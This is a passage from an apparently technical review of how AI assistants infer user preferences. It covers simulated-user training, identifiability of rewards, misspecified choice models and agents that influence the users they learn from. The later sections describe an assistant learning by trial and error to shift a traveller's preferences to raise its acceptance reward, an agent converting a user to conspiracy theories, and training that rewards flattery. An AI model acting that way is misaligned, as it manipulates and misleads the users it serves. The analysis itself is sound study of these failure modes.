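Part of the reason may be that users' own selections vary. Five months later, 18 of them went through four of their old questions again. Their new selections predicted their old ones with a score of 0.67, about the same as GPT-5's on those questions, and individual scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.95. Some changes had an obvious cause. One user had wanted a report on fall detection to start with definitions because it was for other people, but didn't need them when reading it for themselves. Like the three business trips that misled the flight assistant, this choice depended on a hidden context. No amount of past data would reveal which reader the user had in mind this time, but a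 checklist lets the user specify it.

A sample of 19 people from one profession can support the claim that past selections are worth keeping for this kind of work, but not an estimate of how much past selections would help a traveller, whose choices involve real costs and who makes a few bookings a year instead of hundreds of selections in five weeks.

### Training against simulated users

An assistant can also learn by practice, trying different replies and keeping what works. This takes thousands of conversations in which the designer knows what the user wanted, and hardly any real conversations come with that information. Designers therefore invent users with known preferences and have a language model play them.

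Wang, Yin and colleagues at Amazon (2026) wrote 128 characters for this purpose in *PB-GRPO*. Each has one of 32 hidden preferences, and the four characters who share a preference differ in personality and situation. One is a design student whose father keeps comparing her with a more successful cousin. She tells the assistant that she feels worn out, and her hidden preference is for someone to listen without giving advice. Her answers get shorter if the assistant offers tips, and she opens up if it acknowledges how hard she has tried. Claude Sonnet 4 plays the characters for up to eight rounds, then reads the whole conversation and gives the assistant a reward from 0 to 1 for how well it met the hidden preference.

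The training algorithm, GRPO, runs several conversations from the same opening and reinforces the replies in those that scored above average. It normally divides each difference from the average by the spread of scores for that opening. This can exaggerate trivial differences. Suppose four conversations with one character score 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, while four with another score 0.59, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.61. The best conversation is 0.3 above average for the first character and 0.01 above for the second. After dividing by the spreads of 0.187 and 0.007, these become 1.6 and 1.4, so the algorithm treats them as almost equally important. The new method calculates the spread over all the characters who share a hidden preference:

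$$\hat{A}_{q,i} = \frac{r_{q,i} - \mu_q}{\sigma_k}$$

Here *r* is the score of conversation *i* with character *q*, μ is that character's average, and σ is the spread for preference group *k*. If the two characters in the example share a preference, σ is 0.132 and the results are 2.3 and 0.08, so the algorithm now learns mostly from the conversation that made a real difference.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way and tested it on 100 new characters. A conversation counted as a success if its score passed 0.70. The model succeeded in 63.8% of conversations, compared with 54.6% for ordinary GRPO and 38.5% for a method that calculates the spread over all characters together. Using the same preference groups for training and scoring seems to help, at least with these characters.

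It is less clear how much the model learned about inferring preferences, because it is given a description of the character, which a real assistant wouldn't have. Wang, Yin and colleagues list only the character's preference and the rules for her reactions as hidden from the model. In their printed example, the design student's background says that she wants to talk about feeling worn down and doesn't want another list of things to do better. If the model is given that background, there is little left to infer. The same language model also plays the user and judges the result, so a response that fits its mistaken assumptions about what a tired student wants will count as a success. The researchers acknowledge that no people checked the scores.

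#### Credit for single turns

A score for a whole conversation doesn't show how each reply affected it, and Bose and colleagues blamed this problem for their trained policy's poor questions. In *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide the reward among the assistant's turns without asking anyone to rate them. They start with two copies of a language model and keep one fixed. For each word or part of a word in the assistant's replies, they take the logarithm of the ratio between the two copies' probabilities. They train the other copy so that the sum of these logarithms over a conversation predicts whether it went well.

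The numbers for single words turn out to be erratic, but their sum over a turn settles down quickly. If *R* is that sum for turn *k*, the turn's share of the final reward is

$$w_k = \frac{\exp(R_k / \eta)}{\sum_j \exp(R_j / \eta)}$$

where η controls how evenly the turns share the reward. With η = 1 and sums of 2, 1 and 0 for three turns, the shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. A conversation that scored 0.8 would then give its turns rewards of about 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07.

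In one test, a simulated student asked for help with a mathematics problem but left out part of it. The method soon gave most of the credit to the assistant's first reply, which cleared up the ambiguity. This matches common sense, and assistants trained this way did better than those trained on the final score alone. But the method assigns credit based on patterns across conversations, so a polite opening that happens to be common in successful ones will get credit whether or not it helped.

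### What simulated people can hide

Qiu and colleagues compared their simulated users with 500 real people, who rated their preferences for each feature of a flight and then made five choices, each from three flights. The trained models and the Bayesian program all did substantially worse with these people than with the simulated users. Participants' ratings predicted their choices only 60% of the time. A rating from 1 to 5 is a crude summary of what someone wants from a flight, so the other 40% of choices weren't necessarily wrong.

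The simulated users had also made the original models look worse than they were. Two in five of the 624 preferred expensive flights, while most of the real participants wanted cheap ones. When Qiu and colleagues kept only the simulated users whose preferences matched those that participants had reported, the original Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to about 60%. The original models also did well from the start with the real participants by guessing what most people want, but they didn't improve as they saw more choices. Training on the Bayesian program's guesses still helped some of the models with real people, but by much less than one would expect from the jump from 37% to 76%.

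The models trained on the Bayesian program's guesses even did better with real people than the program itself. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that language models cope better with noise. But their program kept β infinite, which assumes that people always pick the option they prefer, and real people sometimes pick carelessly. A program with a finite β would be a fairer comparison, and would probably produce better training data.

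Simulations can still help researchers decide what to test on people. Balepur and colleagues first used their recorded data to find out, without taking up participants' time, which information best predicted users' selections. Past selections were better predictors than papers or self-written rules. They then tested the same sources on new questions, only ten from each of 18 people, and past selections again did best.

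## How a few choices can mislead

An assistant can record every booking correctly and still misunderstand the traveller. The bookings may fit several preferences equally well. The assistant may also be wrong about which flights the traveller was choosing from, or about how the traveller chooses, for instance by taking a habit of booking late as a sign that they don't mind high fares. A well-chosen question can show which of several matching preferences the traveller has, but it won't correct a false assumption about how people choose.

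### When the choices fit more than one preference

Suppose the assistant considers two explanations for why the traveller picks flight B. Either saving an hour is worth €40 to them and they don't mind stops, or avoiding a stop is worth €160 to them and they don't mind the time. Flight B costs €120 more than flight A but saves four hours and one stop, so after the fare it is worth €40 more than A to the traveller under either explanation. With β = 0.05 per euro, the traveller therefore picks B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88, in both cases.

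The assistant starts by giving each explanation a probability of 50%. The traveller then takes ten trips on which the nonstop flight always costs €120 more and saves exactly four hours. Any choice the traveller makes is equally likely under both explanations, so the posterior stays at 50:50, even after a thousand more trips like these. The assistant can predict the traveller's bookings on such trips very well without knowing the reason for them.

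A choice between flights C and D helps tell the explanations apart. D also costs €120 more and avoids a stop, but it saves only two hours. A traveller who minds time values those hours at €80, so they prefer C by €40, while one who minds stops prefers D by €40. If the traveller picks D, the probability that they mind stops rises from 50% to 88%. A second such choice raises it to 98%.

The assistant learns very little from trips where both explanations predict nearly the same choices. If each nonstop saved five hours instead of four, a traveller who minds time would prefer it by €80 and one who minds stops by €40. Ten picks of the nonstop in a row would raise the probability of the time explanation to just 75%, a smaller rise than from a single choice between C and D. Even that 75% depends on β, because the only evidence for the time explanation is that a time-minded traveller would make slightly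 fewer mistakes. If β were 0.2, both kinds of traveller would almost always pick the nonstop, and the probability would stay at about 50%.

The traveller may also mind both travel time and stops. If saving an hour is worth *w* euros and avoiding a stop is worth *k* euros, any values with 4*w* + *k* = 160 predict the same choices between A and B. For example, a traveller who values an hour at €20 and avoiding a stop at €80 fits this equation, and is indifferent between C and D. One choice between C and D therefore narrows the possible values a lot but doesn't determine them exactly.

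### Which ambiguities matter

Ng and Russell observed that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, but left open how much this matters. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions remain possible given each kind of evidence, even when the agent has unlimited data and the right choice model. It groups together reward functions that would produce the same data. The agent can't tell the members of a group apart, but this does no harm if they all lead to the same decision. For a traveller who will only ever choose between flights like A and B, the assistant doesn't need to know whether time or stops matter.

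Their main results for a fixed environment are:

| Evidence, in unlimited amounts | What it leaves open | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| The user's softmax policy | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of a step | Yes |
| Comparisons without mistakes | At least the scale of the rewards, and sometimes everything but their order and sign | Not always, if outcomes depend on chance |
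| Comparisons with exponential noise, between segments of any length | Nothing, for steps that can actually happen | Yes |

*Potential shaping* changes a reward function by giving each state *s* a number Φ(*s*) and adding the change in that number to the reward for each step:

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma \, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here *s*′ is the next state. Suppose Φ is 50 while the traveller is changing planes in Vienna and 0 everywhere else, and there is no discounting. The new reward function adds 50 when they arrive in Vienna and subtracts 50 when they leave, so the total for every trip stays the same. An assistant can use either reward function and make the same bookings, even if the airlines change their routes. But a designer who reads the new function to learn the traveller's preferences will wrongly think the traveller likes Vienna.

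Moving reward between outcomes is more dangerous. Suppose a traveller makes a connection nine times in ten, and gets 100 for making it and −400 for missing it, which averages 50. A reward function that gives 0 for making the connection and 500 for missing it also averages 50, so it predicts the same bookings. If the connection later works only half the time, the true average falls to −150, but the average under the wrong function rises to 250. An assistant using that function would seek out the connection the traveller is most likely to miss.

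Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the agent learns from behaviour of this kind and the probabilities of outcomes then change, the learned reward can take any value for the affected actions. The proof assumes that the reward for a step can depend on its outcome, as it does in the example. Asking the traveller to compare a trip where the connection worked with one where it didn't would reveal the mistake immediately.

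In the last row of the table, the agent can learn more from noisy comparisons than from perfect ones, as it did with the three types of traveller. Comparing segments of different lengths also removes the problem that Knox and colleagues found, in which adding a constant to every step's reward leaves all the choices unchanged. But this result holds only if the noise follows the exponential model exactly and the agent sees each comparison many times. The agent may not learn the whole reward function of a real traveller who answers each question once.

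Combining two kinds of evidence reduces the ambiguity if each can rule out reward functions that the other can't. But within one environment, most kinds of evidence leave similar ambiguities. Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting evidence from several environments instead, as offering C and D did on a small scale.

### When values and biases explain the same behaviour

All these results assume that the agent knows how the user gets from preferences to choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what the agent can learn if it doesn't. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skills, mistakes and biases. They assume that the agent sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*), but knows it perfectly, including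 what the person would do in situations that have never come up, so it would learn nothing from another menu.

Every possible reward function still fits. For any *R*, there is some planner that turns it into π, such as one that ignores *R* and always produces π. A less trivial alternative comes from reversing both parts of the explanation. Let −*p* be the planner that treats a reward function the way *p* would treat its negative. Then

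$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

A rational traveller who values an hour at €50 scores flight A at −650 and flight B at −570, and picks B because its score is higher. An anti-rational traveller who loves high fares and long journeys scores A at 650 and B at 570, but always picks the flight with the lowest score, so they also book B. The two travellers make the same choice from every list. If an assistant concluded that the traveller was anti-rational, and then tried to choose better than the traveller does, it would book the slowest and most expensive flight it could find.

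The exponential choice model allows the same reversal, because changing the sign of both β and the rewards leaves every probability unchanged. Designers rule this out by assuming β is positive. This is a very safe assumption about people, but the agent could not have learned it from the choices.

#### Why simplicity doesn't help

A preference for simple explanations can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite, even though the anti-rational traveller sounds far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Adding two minus signs to a program for the sensible explanation turns it into a program for the reversed one, so the two explanations are about equally simple.

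Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour may even favour useless explanations. In one, the person has no preferences and simply behaves as they do. In another, they get a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else. Each needs only a program for the person's behaviour plus a line or two. No explanation can be much shorter, because every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour.

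A sensible explanation would also have to describe the person's biases in detail. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this detail makes the sensible explanation longer than the useless ones. The result about reversed values doesn't depend on this conjecture.

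Both arguments require a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as negation take little code. Someone could invent a language that expresses the true explanation in a single character, but they would have to know the true explanation first.

#### What can break the tie

People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about values or rationality that don't come from observing behaviour. The assumption that people usually pick what they like is enough to dismiss the anti-rational traveller. It is less helpful for someone who smokes every day but wishes they could stop, because it suggests that they simply like smoking.

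Evidence about how a person reached a decision can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner. She may want the money and have concluded that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may have concluded from his confidence that he does have them, and want to flatter him by letting him win because she is attracted to him. The two reward functions are exact opposites here, but both lead her to call.

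If we could see that Alice's decision depended on her cards and not on Bob's manner, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would need to know which parts of her thinking represent the cards and which represent Bob, and that is much harder to work out for a brain than for a program with descriptive variable names. In practice we would probably watch how she plays when she knows Bob's hand, and interpret her play with the same everyday assumptions about people.

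We could also ask her. The theorem still applies, because her answer is also behaviour, but the agent can now assume that people usually mean what they say. The theorem therefore only rules out learning preferences without assumptions. Designers still have to decide how many kinds of irrationality the agent should consider. An agent that considers more kinds is less likely to overlook the user's actual bias, but it can rule out fewer preferences from the same choices.

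### Users who procrastinate or don't know

One compromise is to let the agent consider a short list of familiar biases. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) included false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*, the tendency to overvalue what is available immediately. In its model, a person multiplies the value of an outcome by 1 / (1 + *kd*), where *d* is the delay and *k* is how impatient they are. Such a person may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

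Suppose someone with *k* = 1 sets out for a vegetarian café six steps away, on a route that passes a doughnut shop after three steps. A doughnut is worth 6 when they eat it and −2 one step later, or 4 in total. The café meal is worth 2 when they eat it and 8 one step later, or 10 in total. At the starting point, the discounted values are 1.29 for the café and 1.10 for the doughnut, so they head for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the discounted values are 2.1 for the café and 5 for the doughnut, so they go in. Evans and colleagues call a person *naive* if they don't foresee this change of mind and *sophisticated* if they do. A sophisticated person may take a longer route to avoid the shop.

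The agent considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error, and uses Bayes' rule to evaluate them jointly. In one test, a person chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once, taking the long way round to the café. An agent that allowed only for random error concluded that the person preferred doughnuts. The agent that also allowed for temptation put the probability that the person preferred the café at 0.59, because the detour made sense only for someone trying to avoid the doughnuts.

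When 50 people saw the same three trips, 54% of them also inferred a preference for the café, which Evans and colleagues take as support for their model. But the margin of error was seven percentage points, so the result is consistent with an even split. The person on the map was also only a drawing, with no real preferences to check the answers against. The result still shows that counting choices can be a poor guide to what someone values.

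People's inferences also depend on what else they know. After seeing the walker go to the café twice, 120 people rated temptation as the best explanation for ending up at the doughnut shop, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation for the detour. Other participants saw the trips without this history and mostly wrote explanations involving preferences or mistaken beliefs. For instance, the walker on the detour might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

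The same ambiguity arises with flights. A traveller who intends to book early but keeps putting it off will pay high last-minute fares. An assistant that doesn't consider procrastination will infer that the traveller cares little about price, and may then keep booking expensive flights for someone who is trying to save money.

### How much a wrong choice model costs

No list of biases will be complete, so designers need to know how much a small error in the choice model can distort the estimate of the user's preferences. Sometimes the effect is small. Suppose the traveller values an hour at €40 and doesn't mind stops, but chooses more carelessly than the assistant assumes, with a β of 0.025 instead of 0.05. They pick B over A 73% of the time. The assistant mistakes this carelessness for a weaker preference for saving time and estimates that an hour is worth €35 to them, which is only €5 too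 low.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that other errors do far more damage. In one of their examples, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to infer whether they prefer high or low numbers. The agent's model of people is correct except that it leaves out one quirk. People who prefer the very lowest numbers are also unusually drawn to a tiny range next to 1. The range is so narrow that they hardly ever pick from it, so the model's predictions are almost perfect overall. But if the agent's only observation falls in that range, it infers that the person prefers high numbers when they actually prefer low ones.

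The general theorem covers any decision problem with continuous actions, any assumed model and any finite set of observations. In every such case, there is a possible user whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, but whose reward function is very far from the one that best fits the observations. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the user would have to depart from the model exactly where the agent happened to observe them.

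They also prove a more encouraging result. If θ\* stands for the numbers that define the user's reward function and θ̃ for the agent's estimate of them, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c} \, \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde{\pi})\right]$$

The right-hand side measures the distance between the assumed behaviour π̃ and the user's actual behaviour π\*, averaged over the situations the user encounters. Halving that distance halves the largest possible squared error in the estimate.

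The constant *c* comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising one of the numbers in θ makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a simple maze in which a sensible person breaks this rule. The proof also assumes that only one reward function fits the user's behaviour, so it doesn't apply when the assistant can't tell a dislike of long flights from a dislike of stops.

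The guarantee can also be too loose to help. Hong and colleagues derive another formula for users who are *myopic*, meaning that they discount the future too heavily. One set of their simulations had five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a correct discount factor of 0.98. If a user's discount factor were 0.95 instead, the formula would give an upper limit of 900 on the distance between the assumed and actual behaviour. The unknown reward lay between 1 and 4, so its squared error could not exceed 9 even without the guarantee. The guarantee would rule out some of these possible errors only if *c* were above 200.

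The experiments are therefore better evidence than the formula. Simulated users walked through small mazes or landed a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander. Some were short-sighted, some misunderstood how their actions worked, and some were still learning to play. In every case, small errors in the model of the user led to small errors in the inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues then collected landings from ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. These people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, which can mislead an agent inferring where they wanted to land. The agent's estimate of the landing site improved as its model moved from near-perfect play toward the imitation policy. But Hong and colleagues improved the model by mixing in the policy that had generated the data. A real designer doesn't have that policy, and may correct one error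 in the model while leaving others in place.

Some of the work they cite suggests that designers should try to identify particular biases. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour on several similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. In 2021, Lawrence Chan and colleagues found that an agent that knows which bias a person has can sometimes learn more from that person than from a perfectly rational one.

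### Users who act and users who teach

A user who knows that the agent is learning may try to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) calls people *literal* if they just pursue what they want and *pedagogic* if they choose actions that will teach the agent. In the paper's example, a robot is learning whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to walk on the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

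Suppose the robot thinks the grass is equally likely to be forbidden or allowed, then sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, the probability that the grass is forbidden rises to two thirds. If it assumes the person is teaching, it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, since a teacher would have used the grass if they could. But if the person was literal, they may have chosen the pavement at random, so the robot shouldn't be certain.

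Milli and Dragan prove that mistaking a literal person for a teacher is at least as bad as mistaking a teacher for a literal person. A robot that treats people as literal does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal person, because the teacher chooses actions that help it. With a literal person, no robot does better than one that treats them as literal, including one that mistakes them for a teacher. The proof assumes that people who try to teach don't make things worse.

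They tested this on data from 60 people who had crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Everyone earned points for their own route. The experimenters told only one group that a learner would see their route and that they would get the learner's points as a bonus. The robot had to infer from the routes which colours were safe. As the theory predicts, treating literal people as teachers gave significantly worse results than treating teachers as literal. Even with the people who were trying to teach, assuming they were literal worked slightly better than assuming they were teaching, though that difference wasn't significant.

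One reason is that people teach inconsistently. The literal model described 30% of the people trying to teach better than the teaching model did. But in simulations with this mixture, a robot that assumed people were teaching was still right 90% of the time and beat the robot that used the literal model. The real participants must also have departed from the teaching model in ways that nobody identified.

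#### Better predictions, worse inferences

The teaching model predicted the would-be teachers' routes better than the literal model did, yet it was no better for working out what they knew. Milli and Dragan give a small numerical example of how this can happen, which we can restate with flights. Nine travellers choose among a cheap, a middling and a fast flight:

| Traveller | Cheap | Middling | Fast |
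|---|---|---|---|
| Three price-minded | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Six time-minded | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Time-minded and price-minded travellers both picked the middling flight a third of the time. An accurate model predicts both rates correctly. A less accurate model predicts the correct rate for price-minded travellers but predicts two thirds for time-minded travellers.

An assistant starts with a 50% probability that a traveller is time-minded. If the traveller picks the middling flight, that probability stays at 50% under the accurate model but rises to two thirds under the inaccurate one. Two of the three people who picked that flight were time-minded, so the inaccurate model gives the better answer.

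This happened because the assistant's starting assumption was also wrong. It assumed that half of the group were time-minded travellers, when two thirds were, and the error in the second model happened to offset this. If the assistant had started from the right proportions, the accurate model would have given two thirds as well. This helps reconcile the example with Hong and colleagues' result, because improving the choice model lowers the upper limit on the agent's error when everything else is right, but can increase the actual error when something else is wrong.

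### Options the user never had

An agent with the right model of how people choose can also be misled if it is wrong about which options they chose from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, and who never noticed a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

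The traveller who never saw the €260 flight can mislead the assistant just as quickly. Suppose that flight takes five hours nonstop, like B, and that an hour is worth €40 to the traveller. The assistant gives a 1% probability to the idea that the traveller enjoys paying high fares, with every extra euro making a flight one euro better for them. The traveller sees only A and B, and picks B. If the assistant knows they saw only those two, the probability stays at about 1%. If it assumes they also saw the €260 flight, one booking raises the probability to 17%, and a second raises it to 80%.

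Freedman and colleagues compared different mistakes of this kind in simulation. The simulated user demonstrated the best route available to them across a grid containing lava. The agent then inferred the reward function using a wrong choice set. The loss is how much worse it performed than an agent that knew the right set, averaged over 24 cases for each kind of mistake:

| The agent's mistake | Could the user have chosen the best option? | Average loss | Agent's confidence |
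|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out options the user had | Yes | 0.04 | Usually too high |
| Adds options the user lacked | Yes | −0.04 | Usually too low |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 | Usually too high |
| Adds options the user lacked | No | 0.228 | Usually too low |
| Does both | No | 2.059 | Varied |

A negative loss means that the wrong choice set happened to help. In at least half the cases of every kind, the mistake caused no loss, so a few very bad cases account for the large average in the last row. In the worst of these, the user had only poor routes to choose from and picked the least bad one, which was the worst route in the set the agent had assumed. The agent concluded that the user wanted long routes with plenty of lava, the opposite of the truth.

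Freedman and colleagues prove why the first two averages cancel exactly. If the user would choose the same option from either set, swapping the user's actual set with the one the agent assumes turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one. When both versions are equally likely, the average loss is zero. This is reassuring about a large collection of varied mistakes, but it doesn't help a designer whose agent makes the same mistake every time, such as always assuming that travellers read the second page of results.

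Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set when in doubt, because the worst failures happen only when the agent leaves out options that the user had. This is sensible when users can generally find the best option. But travellers often can't find the best flight, and an assistant that assumes a large choice set will treat every good flight they missed as one they rejected. It would do better to record which flights were on the screen.

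### What gives each failure away

The agent can detect from its posterior when several reward functions explain the user's choices equally well. It predicts new choices well, but they no longer change the probabilities, and the remaining reward functions rank options it hasn't yet offered differently. The agent can search for such options before the difference matters. It would then find flights C and D, where the user's choice would distinguish a preference for less travel time from a preference for fewer stops.

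A wrong choice model often shows up as poor predictions. Under both explanations of the traveller's choices between A and B, the traveller should pick B 88% of the time. If they pick B on only five of ten trips, a count that low would happen by chance about four times in a thousand. Something that both explanations share is then probably wrong, such as β, the choice set or a missing circumstance like who paid for the three business trips. The posterior doesn't reveal this error and stays at 50:50, because Bayes' rule only compares the explanations with each other. Good predictions don't prove that the model is right either, since an agent can predict every cigarette a smoker will have and still be wrong about whether they want to smoke.

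If the agent assumes too small a choice set, it can discover the error when the user picks something it thought was unavailable. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the agent then fall back on some safe default behaviour. If the agent instead counts options that the user never saw, no choice will contradict its assumption, and the only clue may be a strange conclusion, such as that a traveller enjoys high fares. The agent can check by asking the traveller which flights they looked at.

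When the agent mistakes a bias for a preference, the user's choices alone may not reveal the mistake, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies. For example, a traveller who always books late seems not to care about fares until they say they wish they had booked sooner.

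## When the agent influences the choices it learns from

So far, the assistant has learned from the traveller's choices without affecting what the traveller wants. But it also decides which flights they see. After the traveller picks Flight 2, the assistant raises its estimate of how much they care about time and puts faster flights at the top of the next list. It then updates its estimate from the traveller's choice on that list and uses the new estimate to make the following one. A designer who retrains an assistant on users' ratings creates a slower version of the same loop.

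One problem is that the data cover only what the assistant offered. Suppose it shows only two fast flights, Flight 2 and another scoring 0.2 for cheapness and 0.8 for shortness. Flight 2 is better by 0.1 for all three types of traveller, so with β = 4 each type picks it 60% of the time. Whichever flight the traveller picks, the probability that they are price-minded stays at 5%. A cruder assistant that counts bookings would do worse, because after ten trips it would treat all ten bookings of fast flights as evidence that the traveller prefers speed. Showing Flight 1 next to Flight 2 (in effect, query one) would give the traveller a chance to correct either assistant.

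The traveller may also adapt to what the assistant shows them. After a year of nonstop flights, a connection can feel like a hardship, and someone who never sees a fare below €300 may come to think of €300 as normal. The assistant's newer data then accurately describe preferences that it helped to create.

Training can favour an assistant that changes the traveller's preferences, if the new preferences are easier to satisfy. Suppose the assistant makes one suggestion per trip, and the designer rewards it for each suggestion the traveller accepts. Cheap flights are hard to find, so a price-minded traveller accepts only 60% of the suggestions. If the assistant keeps warning about budget airlines, the traveller gets annoyed and accepts 40% on the next two trips. After that, the traveller prefers expensive flights, which are easy to find, and accepts 90%. Over ten trips, the warnings raise the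 expected number of accepted suggestions from six to eight. The assistant can learn to give these warnings through trial and error, without anyone programming it to do so.

### Whose preferences should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to cover users who change. At each step *t*, the user has a *cognitive state* θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge an outcome. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The agent's action affects both the world and the user, so the transition function gives the probability of both together:

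$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

A designer could make θ part of the ordinary state, as with who pays for a trip. This would let the agent predict how the user changes, but it wouldn't settle which θ to use when evaluating the agent's actions. The traveller may judge the same booking differently before and after the warnings.

In the paper's main example, an agent can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but at +100 once they have turned him into a conspiracy theorist. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at that step, showing him the theories totals −100 over one step, 0 over two and +100 over three. Over three or more steps, the best policy is therefore to convert him and keep him converted, although he would have objected at the start.

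Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which gives a different answer to whose preferences should count:

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at that step | Favours making users easier to please |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Permits any influence the final self approves of |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Can lock in preferences the user would have outgrown |
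| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would have had without the agent | Can't help users improve on those preferences, and can still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at that step, with no influence allowed on how they develop | Often leaves the agent nothing useful to do |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, ignoring later steps | Permits influence that pays off at once, and limits what the agent can do |
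| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set the user could come to have | Often leaves the agent nothing useful to do |

Under initial reward, the agent gains nothing by changing the preferences used to score it, but it may resist changes in what the user wants. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the agent learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and draw him back if he loses interest. The agent can also change a user while serving their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An agent that serves his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and then to remain one, even though he now rates every step at −10.

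ParetoUD takes the most cautious approach. It allows a policy π only if every reward function the user could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\left[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right] \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Here π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the agent picks one that it can't improve under one reward function without doing worse under another. This protects Bob, because his original preferences rule out showing him any conspiracy theories. But it gives a veto to every version of the user, including versions that only manipulation could produce.

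Existing systems approximately optimise some of these objectives. A recommender that maximises clicks over time comes closest to optimising real-time reward, because users click according to what they want at that moment. Training language models on comparisons is closer to optimising final reward, because people judge a response after reading it. A response that gains their approval through flattery or omission therefore scores as well as one that deserves it.

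#### Looking less far ahead

The budget-airline warnings raise the total number of accepted suggestions only from the fourth trip onward, so an assistant trained to maximise acceptances over two trips wouldn't be rewarded for giving them. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a user who can switch from one reward function to another but not back. If the changed user would give a higher average reward than the original ever could, influencing the user is always the best policy over a long enough period.

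A short horizon doesn't remove every incentive to influence users' choices. Clickbait gets clicks immediately, but users later stop trusting the recommendations. An agent that looks further ahead can learn to avoid clickbait, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But it can also discover ways of influencing users that take longer to increase its reward.

### Influence that users want

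Avoiding all influence would rule out teachers and therapists, whose job is to change people. An assistant might persuade a traveller to try a night train. The traveller rates the idea at −100 now, but after one trip rates each later one at +100. These numbers are the same as Bob's, yet most people would see nothing wrong with the suggestion. As Carroll and colleagues point out, changing an example's story but not its mathematics can make objectionable influence welcome. The designer therefore can't tell the two apart from the rewards alone, and ParetoUD forbids both.

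The difference seems to be how the change comes about. The night train is a fair suggestion if the assistant describes it honestly and the traveller can easily refuse. It would be manipulative if the assistant hid the cheaper flights to get the traveller to accept it. An agent that respects this difference needs to evaluate its methods as well as the user's eventual satisfaction.

Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score changes in preferences directly. A traveller could then say that they want to learn to enjoy trains, or that they don't want to be talked out of cheap flights. This would help, though an agent might influence those wishes too. Carroll and colleagues also note that people help each other without a theory of whose preferences count, and hope that assistants can reach similarly acceptable compromises. The comparison is imperfect, because an assistant may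 be chosen from thousands of versions for getting the most approval, and friends aren't chosen that way.

### Manipulation learned from user feedback

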